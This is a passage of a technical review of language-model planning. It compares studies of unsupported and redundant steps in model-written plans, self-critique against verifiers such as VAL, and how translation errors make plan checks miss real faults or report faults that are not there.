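The experiments don't isolate the effect of the redundancy stripper, because all three orchestrators had the same 21 agents and no experiment removed it. The stripper also has little chance to remove a detour like the one to C. The five editing programs work on plans that have failed validation, and a fixed rule ends the loop as soon as VAL accepts a plan. VAL would accept the six-step delivery plan, so the loop would end before the stripper could remove the detour.

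Such simple edits fix few of the invalid plans that current models write, even with a correct plan to copy from. The closest evidence comes from Armony and colleagues, whose work inspired the five programs. They use the edits to measure how far a faulty plan is from a correct one, and say they don't mean them as a repair strategy. Their pipeline rotates the steps, renames objects consistently, and keeps the parts that match a reference plan from a symbolic planner. With current models, this raised the share of valid plans on two-step problems from 61% to 71%, a relative gain of 16%. The relative gain was 4.3% on four-step problems and zero on problems with six or eight steps. In two domains where they could compare model generations, the gain on two-step problems was 27.6% for models from 2025 and 11.1% for current ones.

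Automatic deletion can also remove evidence that a reviewer would want. Suppose the goal is the short one, which omits the truck's return, and the model ends its plan with "drive from C to A" when the truck is at B. VAL rejects that step. The truncator then cuts everything after step 5, because the goal already holds at that point, and the plan passes. The failed drive was the only sign that the user wanted the truck back. A reviewer who saw it would have corrected the depot in that step and probably the goal as well.

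Removing the detour to C would discard less definite information. The model may have added the trip by mistake, confused two depots, or picked up a requirement that the formal goal omits. This hardly matters for a delivery that nobody reviews. If someone does approve the plan, showing it with and without the detour preserves that information.

### Can models do without the checker?

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". They reason that a model can't be working out the answer, because it spends a fixed amount of time on each token (the unit of text it produces) however hard the question is. In tests, GPT-4 solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems but almost none when the names were misleading, a change that makes no difference to a planner. They take this as a sign that the model retrieves plans resembling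 ones it has seen.

The claim is out of date as a description of planning ability, because the best model that Corrêa and colleagues tested solved more problems than the strongest conventional planner. The argument about time has also always been weaker than it looks, because it covers only the time spent on a single token. A model that writes out the state after every step does more computation for a longer plan.

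*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) found that GPT-4 planned worse when it verified its own plans than when an external verifier checked them. Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 rejected 100 of 103 valid plans in Mystery Blocksworld, so the self-critique loop discarded nearly every correct plan it produced.

The main reply is *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), in which Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, criticise its own plans for up to ten rounds. They compared this self-critique with feedback from VAL.

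| Problems | One attempt | Self-critique | Feedback from VAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, harder problems | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |

A majority vote over five critiques raised the first self-critique figure to 89.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% on the same problems, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

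The prompt explains much of the difference from the earlier studies. For each action, it instructs the model to look up the preconditions, test them and write down the resulting state, which are the same steps VAL follows. Bohnet and colleagues measured the effect of removing parts of this prompt, using the larger Blocksworld problems. Success after ten rounds was 79.5% with the full prompt and 74.4% without the domain definition. It fell to 64.0% when they also removed the three instructions, and to 57.5% when they no longer asked for a check of each action. The first attempt had already reached 56.1%, so a general request to check the plan helped very little, at least for this model.

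Newer models are even better at judging plans. GPT-5 made very few mistakes when Ramani and colleagues asked it directly whether plans were valid. Kambhampati and colleagues had conceded that a language model could learn to verify plans if no guarantee is required.

A critic must be more reliable in a loop than in a single check. Almost all the errors that remained in the self-critique experiments were false acceptances. They accumulated over the rounds because accepting an invalid plan ends the loop, whereas the model can try again after a valid plan is rejected. Suppose a critic accepts 2% of invalid plans and the model writes nine of them before its first valid one. The chance that the loop stops at an invalid plan is then 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%, compared with zero for VAL with a correct domain model.

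Bohnet and colleagues object that most tasks people care about have no perfect verifier. That is a fair point, but their tests don't show how self-critique would do on such tasks. The problems were all in PDDL, so VAL could have checked every plan. Even when the critique prompt left out the domain definition, the model was judging formal actions in a well-known puzzle.

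## How often model-written plans contain unsupported steps

Estimates of the share of model-written plans that break a precondition range from under a third to about two-thirds. Most of the evidence comes from three studies, and much of the range is explained by differences in which models they tested, how they worded the tasks and how they interpreted the answers.

### Eight current models on short problems

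Between June and September 2026, Armony and colleagues collected plans from eight models, ranging from small open ones such as Qwen3 8B to GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model five sets of 100 problems: two from Blocksworld, one of them with only three blocks, and one each from Logistics, Elevator and Satellite, which involves pointing satellites at targets. They posed each problem with four kinds of prompt, three in English and one in PDDL, and expected 16,000 plans in total. They discarded 5,479 outputs that were empty, timed out or could not be parsed into any plan, which left 10,521.

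The first action violated a precondition in 38.9% of these plans. That was 58.3% of the invalid plans, which implies that about two-thirds of all the plans were invalid. The average plan had 3.55 executable actions before the first violation, while the shortest valid plans averaged 9.47 actions.

| Prompt | Valid plans | Plans with every step executable |
|---|---|---|
| PDDL, with one solved example | 58% | 68% |
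| English, tracking the state after each step | 39% | 57% |
| English, with one solved example | 23% | 33% |
| English, no example | 16% | 39% |

The difference between the two columns is the share of plans in which every step is possible but the goal is not met. In some settings, this was the most common failure. With the state-tracking prompt in Satellite, 96% of plans were executable and 17% were valid. Counting every invalid plan in that setting as one with an unsupported step would misclassify nearly all of them.

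Success also depended heavily on the model. Across all prompts and domains, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote valid plans 54% of the time and GPT 6 Sol 52%, while the four small open models did so between 5% and 11% of the time.

### Planning in advance and acting step by step

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave the language models they tested prose descriptions of 50 tasks, but not the PDDL models. GPT-5 wrote the descriptions from the PDDL files, and the researchers checked them by hand. Forty of the tasks had a solution. Testing four models with six prompting methods and three agent designs produced 1,800 episodes. In 1,200 of these, the model wrote a complete plan in advance (offline). In the other 600, it acted one step at a time (online), and the first impossible action ended the episode.

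GPT-4o had the best offline result when prompted to reason step by step, solving 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78%). Asked directly for a plan, it solved 57.5%, and GPT-4o mini solved 12.5%.

Unsupported steps caused most of the failures. Depending on the prompting method, between 46% and 64% of the offline plans for solvable tasks contained an inapplicable action, and these plans made up 89% of the failures. Between 2.5% and 9% were executable but did not reach the goal, and 1.3% were malformed.

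No combination of model and agent design solved more than 40% of the solvable tasks online, where the agent acts step by step. Impossible actions ended 66% to 68% of the episodes on those tasks and accounted for 84% of the failures. This is odd because acting online is never harder than planning offline in this environment. An agent can look up the whole task, write a plan as it would offline, and then carry it out within its budget of calls.

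Agents could also ask for the current state at any time. The instructions advised them to do so when unsure, but they asked before only 7.3% of their actions. A model planning offline cannot ask for the state either, so the lack of queries does not explain why the same models did worse online. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents commit to single actions before they have a complete plan. Having the same model review each action before it was taken hardly helped. Violations ended 66% of episodes instead of 67%, and the share of episodes that ran out of calls rose from 0.6% to 15%.

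Impossible tasks are another source of unsupported steps. The models recognised that a task had no solution in only 32 of 360 episodes. When they failed to recognise this online, about nine in ten episodes ended with an impossible action.

These failure rates are weak evidence about current models, because the October 2026 study tested much older models that were not trained for long reasoning. It used GPT-4o mini (July 2024 version), GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The researchers chose models without this training because the prompting methods they wanted to test were designed for such models.

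### Hard problems given directly in PDDL

Corrêa and colleagues gave each model the PDDL files themselves, with two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. The tasks were far harder than those in the other two studies, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The researchers also ran every task a second time with all names replaced by random strings.

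| Tasks solved, out of 360 | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names, for example identifying a grid with pushable objects as Sokoban. Memory of similar problems could have helped it there. But it lost seven tasks across those four domains and seven across the four it never recognised, so recognition can't explain much of its success.

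Weaker models depend more on familiar names. As Debnath and colleagues gradually renamed the symbols in 40 Blocksworld tasks, the share of valid plans from Qwen 2.5-72B fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model never declined to answer, so the entire drop came from malformed and inapplicable actions, which the researchers did not count separately.

Corrêa and colleagues report which tasks each model solved, but not how it failed on the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 tasks, or 32%, so at most 32% of its plans had an unsupported step. The share may be lower, because in some of those failures the model may have written an executable plan that missed the goal, or no plan.

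### Why the figures differ so much

Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in two of the studies, which makes it possible to compare them with the model held constant. It solved 68% of the hard tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set, but only 46% of its plans were valid on the much easier problems that Armony and colleagues used. Its results there varied enormously with the prompt:

| Valid plans from Gemini 3.1 Pro | PDDL | English, state tracking | English, one example | English, no example |
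|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, three blocks | 28% | 100% | 34% | 38% |
| Blocksworld, more blocks | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Elevator | 100% | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Logistics | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Satellite | 99% | 25% | 15% | 0% |

With PDDL prompts, the model solved nearly every problem except those in the easiest set, so difficulty can't explain the results in this table. The language of the prompt might, but the English prompts also call for answers in English, which a parser has to turn into formal actions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also described their tasks in prose but required answers with one formal action per line, and the much older GPT-4o solved 78% of them. A prose description alone therefore doesn't prevent a model from planning.

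Some of the zeros seem to come from faults in the test. Almost every plan from every model failed at the first step in five of the twenty combinations of problem set and prompt: the larger Blocksworld problems with the two simpler English prompts, and Logistics with all three English prompts. On the Blocksworld problems with one English example, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro had identical averages on every measure, including 12.85 edits between their plans and the reference plans. When given the same problems in PDDL, the three models wrote valid plans 90% to 100% of the time.

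Three different models are unlikely to make exactly the same mistakes by chance, so a shared fault, such as one in the prompt, the parser or the matching of answers to problem files, would be a better explanation. In the delivery example, a parser that swapped the two places in every drive would turn "Drive from A to C" into `(drive C A)`. The truck isn't at C, so the validator would report an unsupported first step even though the written plan was sound. The researchers' pipeline also tries renaming objects consistently, and this fixed none of the three models' plans, so the cause in Blocksworld is probably not a simple mix-up of block names. Confirming the cause would require the raw answers.

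An older run from the same study supports this. In 2025, o4-mini wrote valid plans 91% of the time across the three-block problems and Logistics combined, with the same four kinds of prompt. That rate would be very unlikely if o4-mini had failed at Logistics in English as completely as GPT 6 Sol did a year later, unless most of its Logistics answers were among the discarded outputs.

If the discarded outputs were spread evenly, the five suspicious combinations would contain a quarter of the plans and account for about 25 of the 38.9 percentage points of first-step failures. The first action requires no state tracking, because the prompt gives the initial state, yet Armony and colleagues interpret failures at that action as a sign that the models don't track the state.

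Answers that stop too early can also distort the results. On the three-block problems with one English example, essentially all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's actions were executable and matched the reference plan, yet only 34% of its plans reached the goal. Plans whose steps are correct but don't reach the goal were probably cut short. They count as invalid even though they contain no unsupported steps.

The amount of reasoning a test allows also matters. For the state-tracking prompt, Armony and colleagues limited the open models to 4,096 tokens of thinking and 1,024 of output. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro used far more reasoning tokens when the names were random, and it sometimes used its full limit of 65,536 on a single task.

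Discarding outputs raised both the success rate and the failure rate in this study. If Armony and colleagues had counted the 5,479 missing plans as failures, the share of valid plans would have fallen from 33% to about 22%. The share with an unsupported first step would also have fallen, from 39% to about 26%, because a missing plan has no steps. The weaker models seem to have lost more outputs than the stronger ones, since the eight models' success rates average 28% while the pooled rate is 33%.

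Finally, newer models are better. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set, and GPT-5 solved 205. Models also differ outside classic planning problems. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) tested models on tasks that involve calling software tools. After one attempt at repair, 23% of planning turns still ended in an invalid plan with gpt-oss-20b, 19% with Qwen3-32B and 4% with GPT-5 mini. Armony and colleagues tested the newest models in any of these studies, so the figures don't cover models released after September 2026.

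### From failed plans to unsupported steps

A single unsupported step makes a plan invalid, so the share of plans that fail is usually much higher than the share of steps that are unsupported. The share of unsupported steps is hard to measure because the simulations stop at the first violation and don't count later steps.

A well-defined alternative is the share of *attempted* steps that are unsupported. If *V* plans stop at an unsupported step, and *E* is the total number of steps executed in all the plans, the rate is

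*r* = *V* / (*E* + *V*)

About half of the plans that Armony and colleagues kept contained an unsupported step, and the average plan had 3.55 executable steps. From these averages, roughly 13% of attempted steps were unsupported. The rate was much higher at the first step. Out of every 100 plans, 39 stopped there and about 12 stopped later. The 61 plans that got past the first step attempted roughly 306 more steps, so the rate after the first step was only about 4%. Part of this drop is due to selection, because plans that pass the first step come more often from stronger models. Even so, if a model gradually lost track of the state, its failure rate would rise later in the plan instead of falling.

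The online episodes of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues are well suited to measuring the share of unsupported steps, because each attempted action either succeeds or ends the episode. Episodes averaged 5.8 actions, and about two-thirds of those on solvable tasks ended with an impossible action, so roughly one attempted action in nine was unsupported. This figure is approximate because the average length may also include the unsolvable tasks.

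*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) comes closest to giving a per-step rate of unsupported actions. Goebel and Zips gave nine models from 2024 and early 2025 the PDDL files for 93 problems in five domains. They measured each plan's execution fidelity, which is the share of its actions that could be executed before the first violation. Execution fidelity was 73.4% for OpenAI's o1 and 13.9% for Llama 405B.

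Readers can easily mistake execution fidelity for the share of steps that are supported. The missing-load plan has an execution fidelity of 60%, but only one step in five is unsupported, because the truck can still drive home if it skips the impossible unloading.

The counts can instead be converted to rates per attempted step. In Barman, where a robot mixes drinks with a limited number of glasses and shakers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking wrote plans averaging 99.9 steps. An average of 20.9 of those steps were executed, and the model solved one of 14 problems. Even if unsupported steps caused all 13 failures, they made up only about 4% of attempted steps. In the Blocks and Elevator domains, the same model wrote about 586 steps for 40 problems without a violation.

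| Study and setting | Plans or episodes with an unsupported step | Attempted steps that were unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Armony and colleagues, all models | about 50% | about 13% |
| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, offline | 46–64% | not available |
| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, online | 66–68% | about 11% |
| Goebel and Zips, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, Barman | at most 93% | at most 4% |
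| Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | at most 32% | not available |

Even a low rate of unsupported steps can ruin most plans, largely because plans can be long. If each step independently has a chance *r* of being unsupported, a plan of *n* steps has no unsupported steps with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a rate of 4%, a six-step plan like the one for the delivery would be executable 78% of the time, but a 100-step plan less than 2% of the time. Real errors are not independent, since a model that gets a rule wrong will break it repeatedly, so the formula gives only a rough estimate. For a 200-step plan to be executable even half the time, the rate would have to be below about 0.35%.

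## How often plans contain redundant steps, and whether models notice them

Nobody seems to have published the most direct measurement, which would be to run Action Elimination or an exact method on valid plans from language models and count the steps that can be removed. Studies of these methods, including the one by Noor and Siddiqui, use plans from conventional planners. The redundancy stripper in *Training the Orchestrator* edits model-written plans, but only after they have failed validation, and it isn't clear what "redundant" means for an invalid plan.

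The true rate is therefore unknown. Published plan lengths can at least show how high it could be.

### How high the rate could be

When every action has a positive cost, a plan with a redundant step is never optimal. Suppose a model writes valid plans for a share *v* of the problems and optimal plans for a share *o* of the same problems. The share of its valid plans that contain a redundant step is then at most

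1 − *o* / *v*

In *Scaling LLM Planning*, Kang (2025) tested language models on 2,296 small workflow problems. A workflow runs services that need input values, and it can ask the user for some of the missing ones. On the solvable problems, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote valid plans 86% of the time and optimal plans 69% of the time. About 20% of its valid plans (1 − 69/86) were therefore not optimal, and at most that share contained a redundant step.

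Some of those plans were probably only suboptimal. For instance, a plan might include asking the user for a customer number and running a service that turns it into an address, when the user could have given the address directly.

The 20% is also not a strict upper limit. Kang counts a plan as optimal if it is no longer than the shortest lowest-cost plan. In this domain, asking the user a question has a cost of 1,000,000 and running a service has a cost of 10, so the lowest-cost plan may run several services to avoid one question. A plan that asks more questions, one of them pointless, could be just as short and count as optimal. The problems had only two to five services, so this probably didn't happen often.

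Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues obtained 365 valid plans from their models offline. Of these, 83% had the optimal length, so at most 17%, or about 62 plans, contained a redundant step. They also scored each valid plan by dividing the optimal length by the plan's length. The six-step delivery plan would score 4/6, or 0.67. No valid plan is shorter than the optimum, so the redundant share of a plan's steps is at most 1 minus its score. The average score was 0.95, so on average at most 5% of the steps in a valid plan were redundant.

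The plans that were too long must have averaged a score of about 0.7, since (0.95 − 0.83) / 0.17 ≈ 0.7. But a plan can score that low without containing any redundant steps. In Gripper, one of the domains in the study, a robot with two grippers carries balls to another room. With two balls, the shortest plan takes five steps: pick up both, move, and drop both. Carrying them one at a time takes seven steps and scores 0.71. None of the seven can be removed, because the robot has to go back for the second ball.

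The ceiling is much higher for the plans that Mantenoglou and colleagues collected for LEXICON. On problems with one constraint, four models without extended reasoning wrote valid plans about 7% of the time and optimal plans about 3%, averaged over models and domains. This gives a ceiling of 54%, based on only about 42 valid plans out of 600.

| Study and models | Valid | Optimal | Valid plans with a redundant step |
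|---|---|---|---|
| Kang, Llama 3.1 405B | 86% | 69% | at most about 20% |
| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, all models, offline | 38% | 32% | at most 17% |
| Mantenoglou and colleagues, four models without extended reasoning | 7% | 3% | at most 54% |

Reasoning models did better in LEXICON. OpenAI's o3 wrote optimal plans for 76% of the Blocksworld problems with one constraint. An optimal plan has no redundant steps, so even if all the other plans were valid, at most 24% of o3's valid plans could have contained one. The optimal share fell to 30% with three constraints and zero with ten, which raises this upper bound to 70% and then 100%.

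A redundancy check on LEXICON problems must account for the constraints. In one problem, an agent must reach a red ball. The shortest plan has 4 steps without the constraints and 14 with them, because a green door must stay locked, the agent must visit a particular room, and a box must end up in another room. A checker that knew only the goal would mark the steps for moving the box as redundant.

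All three studies encouraged short plans. Kang's prompt included a preference for the shorter plan, LEXICON's specified an optimal one, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave the measure of plan quality in each task. People rarely ask for the shortest plan, so the plans they get may well contain more redundant steps. The ceilings also exclude invalid plans, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

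The true rate is at most 17% and could be zero. Measuring it would not be difficult. LEXICON's public repository contains model-written plans and a program that verifies them, so someone would only have to run Action Elimination on the valid plans.

### Labels that look like measurements

Armony and colleagues label some actions in model-written plans "Redundant", but these labels don't measure how often plans contain unnecessary steps. They assign the labels by comparing each plan with a reference plan from a symbolic planner, so a plan may need an action that is labeled "Redundant". In the five-step delivery plan, for example, the loaded truck reaches B through C, while the reference plan drives directly from A to B. The two legs through C have no counterpart in the reference plan, but deleting them would leave the parcel at A. Their procedure for measuring how far a plan is from being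 valid allows for this. After deleting the "Redundant" actions, it tests whether the plan is valid, and if not, it reorders or repairs other actions and adds missing ones.

*LAMB* measures the rate of redundant actions in agents that search for things as they go. In its test environment, ALFWorld, the agent doesn't know at first where household objects are. A new kind of memory lowered the rate by 17.7 percentage points, so the rate must have been at least 17.7% for the agent in the comparison. This figure isn't comparable to the much lower 5% ceiling for the written plans of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, because an agent that has forgotten where it looked can waste many actions in a way that a planner with a full description of the world cannot.

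*Redundant or Necessary?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RedundancyBench, the largest set of labels. It covers 200 recordings of an agent, with over 8,000 steps in total. The agent runs on the model Qwen-3.6-Plus and handles customer requests in retail, telecoms and air travel. It talks to a simulated customer and calls tools, for instance to look up or cancel a reservation.

Hu and colleagues define redundancy by a removal test. If *Z*(*τ*) is 1 when the recording *τ* ends in success and 0 otherwise, step *t* is redundant when

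*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ* without step *t*) = 1

with all other steps unchanged. Like the single-step deletion test for plans, this would miss both halves of the trip to C. It can also flag too much. If the agent looks up the same reservation twice, either lookup can go, so the test marks both as redundant, although the agent needs one of them.

Every lookup is redundant if the test is applied literally, even the one the agent used to find out which reservation to cancel. Lookups don't change the customer's records, so if one is deleted from a recording and every later step is kept, the outcome is still successful. The annotation guidelines avoid this by counting a lookup as necessary if the task requires it, so in practice the labels depend on people's judgement rather than the formula.

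The labelling took three rounds. Simple rules first flagged repeated calls with the same result, calls outside the benchmark's list of correct actions, and messages about errors. Six experts then corrected these flags and, in the third round, checked one another's work. Each recording took about an hour. The experts were told to label a step redundant if they were unsure, or if it combined a necessary call with an unnecessary one.

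The share of redundant steps in RedundancyBench is not a natural rate, mainly because Hu and colleagues added synthetic ones to simulate unexpected situations. They considered the naturally occurring ones too limited by the available tools. They also started with 278 recordings and kept only the successful ones. Some labels don't reflect poor planning, since a call that fails because of a network error counts as redundant. Exploration also counts as redundant, such as checking two flights when the customer wants to cancel only one, though *LAMB* would not necessarily count this as waste.

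### Can models find redundant steps?

ACPBench Hard, by Kokel and colleagues, tests this directly. The model must simplify a given plan by removing one action or two consecutive ones, then write out what remains. The plans come from planners and cover 13 domains. If a plan had nothing to remove, the researchers tried to insert an unneeded action or pair of actions. A program accepts an answer if it is a valid plan and contains only steps from the original, in the original order. The delivery plan would suit this test because the trip to C and back is a pair of consecutive actions.

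| Model | Correct simplifications |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 52% |
| o1-preview | 46% |
| o1-mini | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14% |

Training for long reasoning didn't help here. DeepSeek R1 did worse than DeepSeek V3, and o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, although o1-preview was the best model at predicting what an action changes and at choosing the next action. Some wrong answers had causes other than missing a redundant step. Llama 3.1 405B sometimes returned a shorter valid plan with different steps, and sometimes it changed the order. A user might be happy with such a plan, but it doesn't show which steps of the original were unnecessary.

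In other ways the task is easier than reviewing a real plan. It presupposes that something can be removed, so the model never has to conclude that a plan has no redundant steps. The earlier *ACPBench* does include plans from which the action or pair of actions in question cannot be removed, but only in yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o made fewer errors in those formats than when it had to write the simplified plan itself.

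Both versions also leave out redundant steps that are far apart. Suppose a second parcel should stay at A, but the truck loads it at the start, takes it to B and back, and unloads it at the end. Neither the loading nor the unloading can be removed alone, since the parcel has to end up at A, but both can be removed together. Action Elimination would find this pair, but the ACPBench tests would never include it.

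The newest model Kokel and colleagues tested dates from early 2025. Models have become much better at planning since then, so current models would probably score higher.

Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and two more recent models, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models judged whether each step was redundant from that step alone, from a window with three steps on either side, or from the whole recording. Hu and colleagues scored the models on each recording by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged steps that are redundant) and recall (the share of redundant steps that are flagged). The table shows each model's average scores with the amount of context that suited it best.

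| Model and context | Airline | Retail | Telecoms | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole recording | 21.0% | 8.0% | 57.3% | 28.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, window | 19.3% | 9.2% | 46.1% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4o, window | 18.7% | 8.1% | 34.7% | 20.5% |

Hu and colleagues report 24.88%, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as the best result. They give GPT-5.4 an average of 16.69% with the whole recording, but this doesn't match its scores in the three domains. Averaging those scores in the same way as for the other models gives 28.8%, which is higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result. This also affects their conclusion that too much context makes detection worse. The other two models did score lower with the whole recording than with the window, but GPT-5.4's mean rose from 24.3% to 28.8%.

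Even the best model scores low, perhaps partly because of how F1 is calculated. For a recording with no redundant steps, F1 is undefined if the model correctly flags nothing and zero if it flags any step. A model that flags too many steps would therefore score especially low in a domain where many recordings have no redundant steps.

Retail may be such a domain. Hu and colleagues also asked models only whether a recording contained any redundant step. In retail, GPT-5.4 was right 43.18% of the time, whether it saw the window or the whole recording, and GPT-4o got the same score with the window. A judge that flagged every recording would be right exactly as often as recordings contain a redundant step, so the identical scores may mean that the models flagged nearly everything. If so, more than half of the retail recordings had no redundant step, and the models wrongly flagged nearly all of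 those.

Scoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the airline domain, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the benchmark's list of correct actions, which should make unnecessary actions easier to spot. The list raised its score from 12.5% to 24.4% when it judged the whole recording. Hu and colleagues suspect that the models miss dependencies between steps, such as an earlier call that provides information for a later one. Judging steps in isolation produced the lowest scores, between about 7% and 12%.

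*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) reports a much more favourable result. One language model flags redundant, contradictory or missing steps, and a second revises the sequence. The sequences are human demonstrations of household tasks, so the study shows how well models detect faults but not how often models produce them.

| Judge, single pass | Recall | Precision |
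|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |
| Rule-based baseline | 22% | 71% |

Repeating the process raised recall to as much as 90%, with o4-mini as the judge and DeepSeek-R1 as the reviser, but that pairing's precision was only 80%. Gemini 2.5 reached 89% recall and 99% precision as both judge and reviser. The sequence stopped changing within three rounds in 96.5% of cases, which shows only that the judge found no more faults, since even the best pairings missed about a tenth of them.

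Recall covers both missing and unnecessary steps, so there is no separate figure for redundancy. The annotators also seem to have assessed the models' output instead of labelling the actions beforehand, which makes agreement more likely.

In a single pass, o4-mini's F1 score was about 86%, three times GPT-5.4's score in RedundancyBench. GPT-5.4 is the newer model, so the difference must come mainly from the tests. The household sequences are shorter, with about 14 actions per episode, compared with about 40 steps per recording in RedundancyBench. The household figure is based on 1,408 annotated actions in 100 episodes, according to the conference slides for *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*.

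Many of the household faults are also obvious from the goal and a step or two, such as picking up a remote control during a cooking task or turning off a microwave that was never on. The judges did worse when they had to connect distant steps. They missed cases in which someone picked up an object long before using it, and they sometimes flagged necessary preparation as redundant. In a table-setting task, one judge objected to picking up a plate again after putting it down, although the annotator considered the step correct.

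Models may also look for unnecessary steps while they are still planning. Mantenoglou and colleagues examined the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 on LEXICON problems and found that the model first tries to find a valid plan and then tries to shorten it. In one pattern, it replaces a trip back for an object with carrying the object along. This kind of revision can replace steps as well as delete them, but it doesn't guarantee that the final plan has no redundant steps.

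### What a symbolic check and a model judge each need

A symbolic check needs formal input, including the action rules, while a model judge can work with the plan and the goal in ordinary language. This gives the model judge a large advantage for household demonstrations or customer service, where usually nobody has written the action rules. The table compares how each would probably handle some typical steps.

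| Step | Symbolic check | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| The trip to C and back | Finds it | May find it |
| A second parcel that goes to B and back | Finds it | May miss it, because the two steps are far apart |
| A phone call before the delivery | Flags it unless the formal task requires it | May recognise its purpose |
| A lookup that a later step relies on | Flags it unless the domain model covers what the agent knows | May recognise its purpose or wrongly flag it |

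Kang's workflow domain shows how to handle the last case formally, using facts about which values are known. Asking the user for a value adds the fact that it is known, and each service requires its inputs to be known. A question therefore has a causal link to the service that uses the answer, and deleting the question makes that service impossible. Causal links record the dependencies that language models seem to miss in RedundancyBench, but someone has to write the preconditions first.

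An exact method can be wrong only if its formal input is wrong. A model judge can miss redundant steps or flag necessary ones even when its input is correct, and deleting a necessary step can do more harm than keeping a redundant one. At 80% precision, one flag in five is mistaken. The revising model in the household study applies the judge's criticism without simulating the result, so it could delete a step that the task needs.

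Where a domain model exists, VAL can catch such deletions. The judge proposes steps to remove, and VAL tests the remaining plan, much as the program in ACPBench Hard checks the models' answers. But the same domain model would also allow Action Elimination, which needs no language model. A language model could be more useful afterwards, for suggesting why a flagged step might be in the plan, for instance that the driver phones so that the recipient will be at home.

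## When translation errors hide or invent faulty steps

Simulation and deletion tests are exact only for the files and the plan they receive. If translation changes the task, the checker can pass a plan that is faulty for the task the user meant (a false acceptance) or fail a plan that is sound for it (a false rejection). The harm an error causes depends largely on whether anyone notices it.

### Errors in the delivery example

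The table shows the effect of introducing one error at a time into the check of the six-step plan. Step numbers refer to the written plan, and the third column assumes an exact method for finding removable steps. With a faithful translation, the validator accepts the plan and the analysis flags only steps 1 and 2, the detour.

| Translation error | Validator's verdict | Steps flagged | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
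| None | Valid | 1, 2 | Correct result |
| The translator adds the missing load step to the missing-load plan | Valid | 1, 2 | Hides an unsupported step |
| Step 4 says "drive a d", there is no depot D, and the parser picks "drive a b" | Valid | 1, 2 | Hides an impossible step |
| Step 5 says "offload b" and the parser picks "load b" | Fails at step 5 | Not run | Invents an unsupported step |
| The translator drops step 3 | Fails at step 5 | Not run | Invents an unsupported step |
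| The translator drops steps 1 and 2 | Valid | None | Hides the detour |
| `unload` lacks the precondition `parcel-in-truck` | Valid | 1, 2, 3 | Makes loading look pointless |
| `load` lacks its add effect | Fails at step 5 | Not run | Invents an unsupported step |
| `load` lacks its delete effect | Valid | 1, 2 | No visible effect on this plan |
| `drive` lacks its delete effect | Valid | 1, 2, 6 | Makes the return look pointless |
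| The goal lacks the truck's return | Valid | 1, 2, 6 | Makes the return look pointless |

In the "offload" row, the written step is three edits away from both "unload b" and "load b", so a parser that breaks the tie by choosing "load b" reverses the step.

If a translator drops a step, the validator may report a fault that isn't in the original plan or miss one that is. For example, omitting step 3 makes a sound delivery plan fail validation. But if the translator treats "swing by C first" as irrelevant and omits the whole detour, the validator passes the remaining four steps and the user approves them, even though the driver will follow all six.

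The last two rows produce the same flags for different reasons. If the goal omits the truck's return, nothing needs the truck to be at A at the end. If driving never removes the truck from its old location, the truck counts as being at A throughout. The deletion test catches both errors, but a backward trace of causal links catches only the omitted goal. In the other case, step 6 is still the last step to supply `(truck-at A)`, so it keeps its link to the goal.

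### Why omissions have predictable effects

In the simple STRIPS form, where preconditions can only require facts to be true, each kind of omission affects the checker in one direction. Suppose an action *a* has lost some of its delete effects and only the set *d* remains. Let *s* be the correct state before the action and *t* the state that the validator has computed. Then

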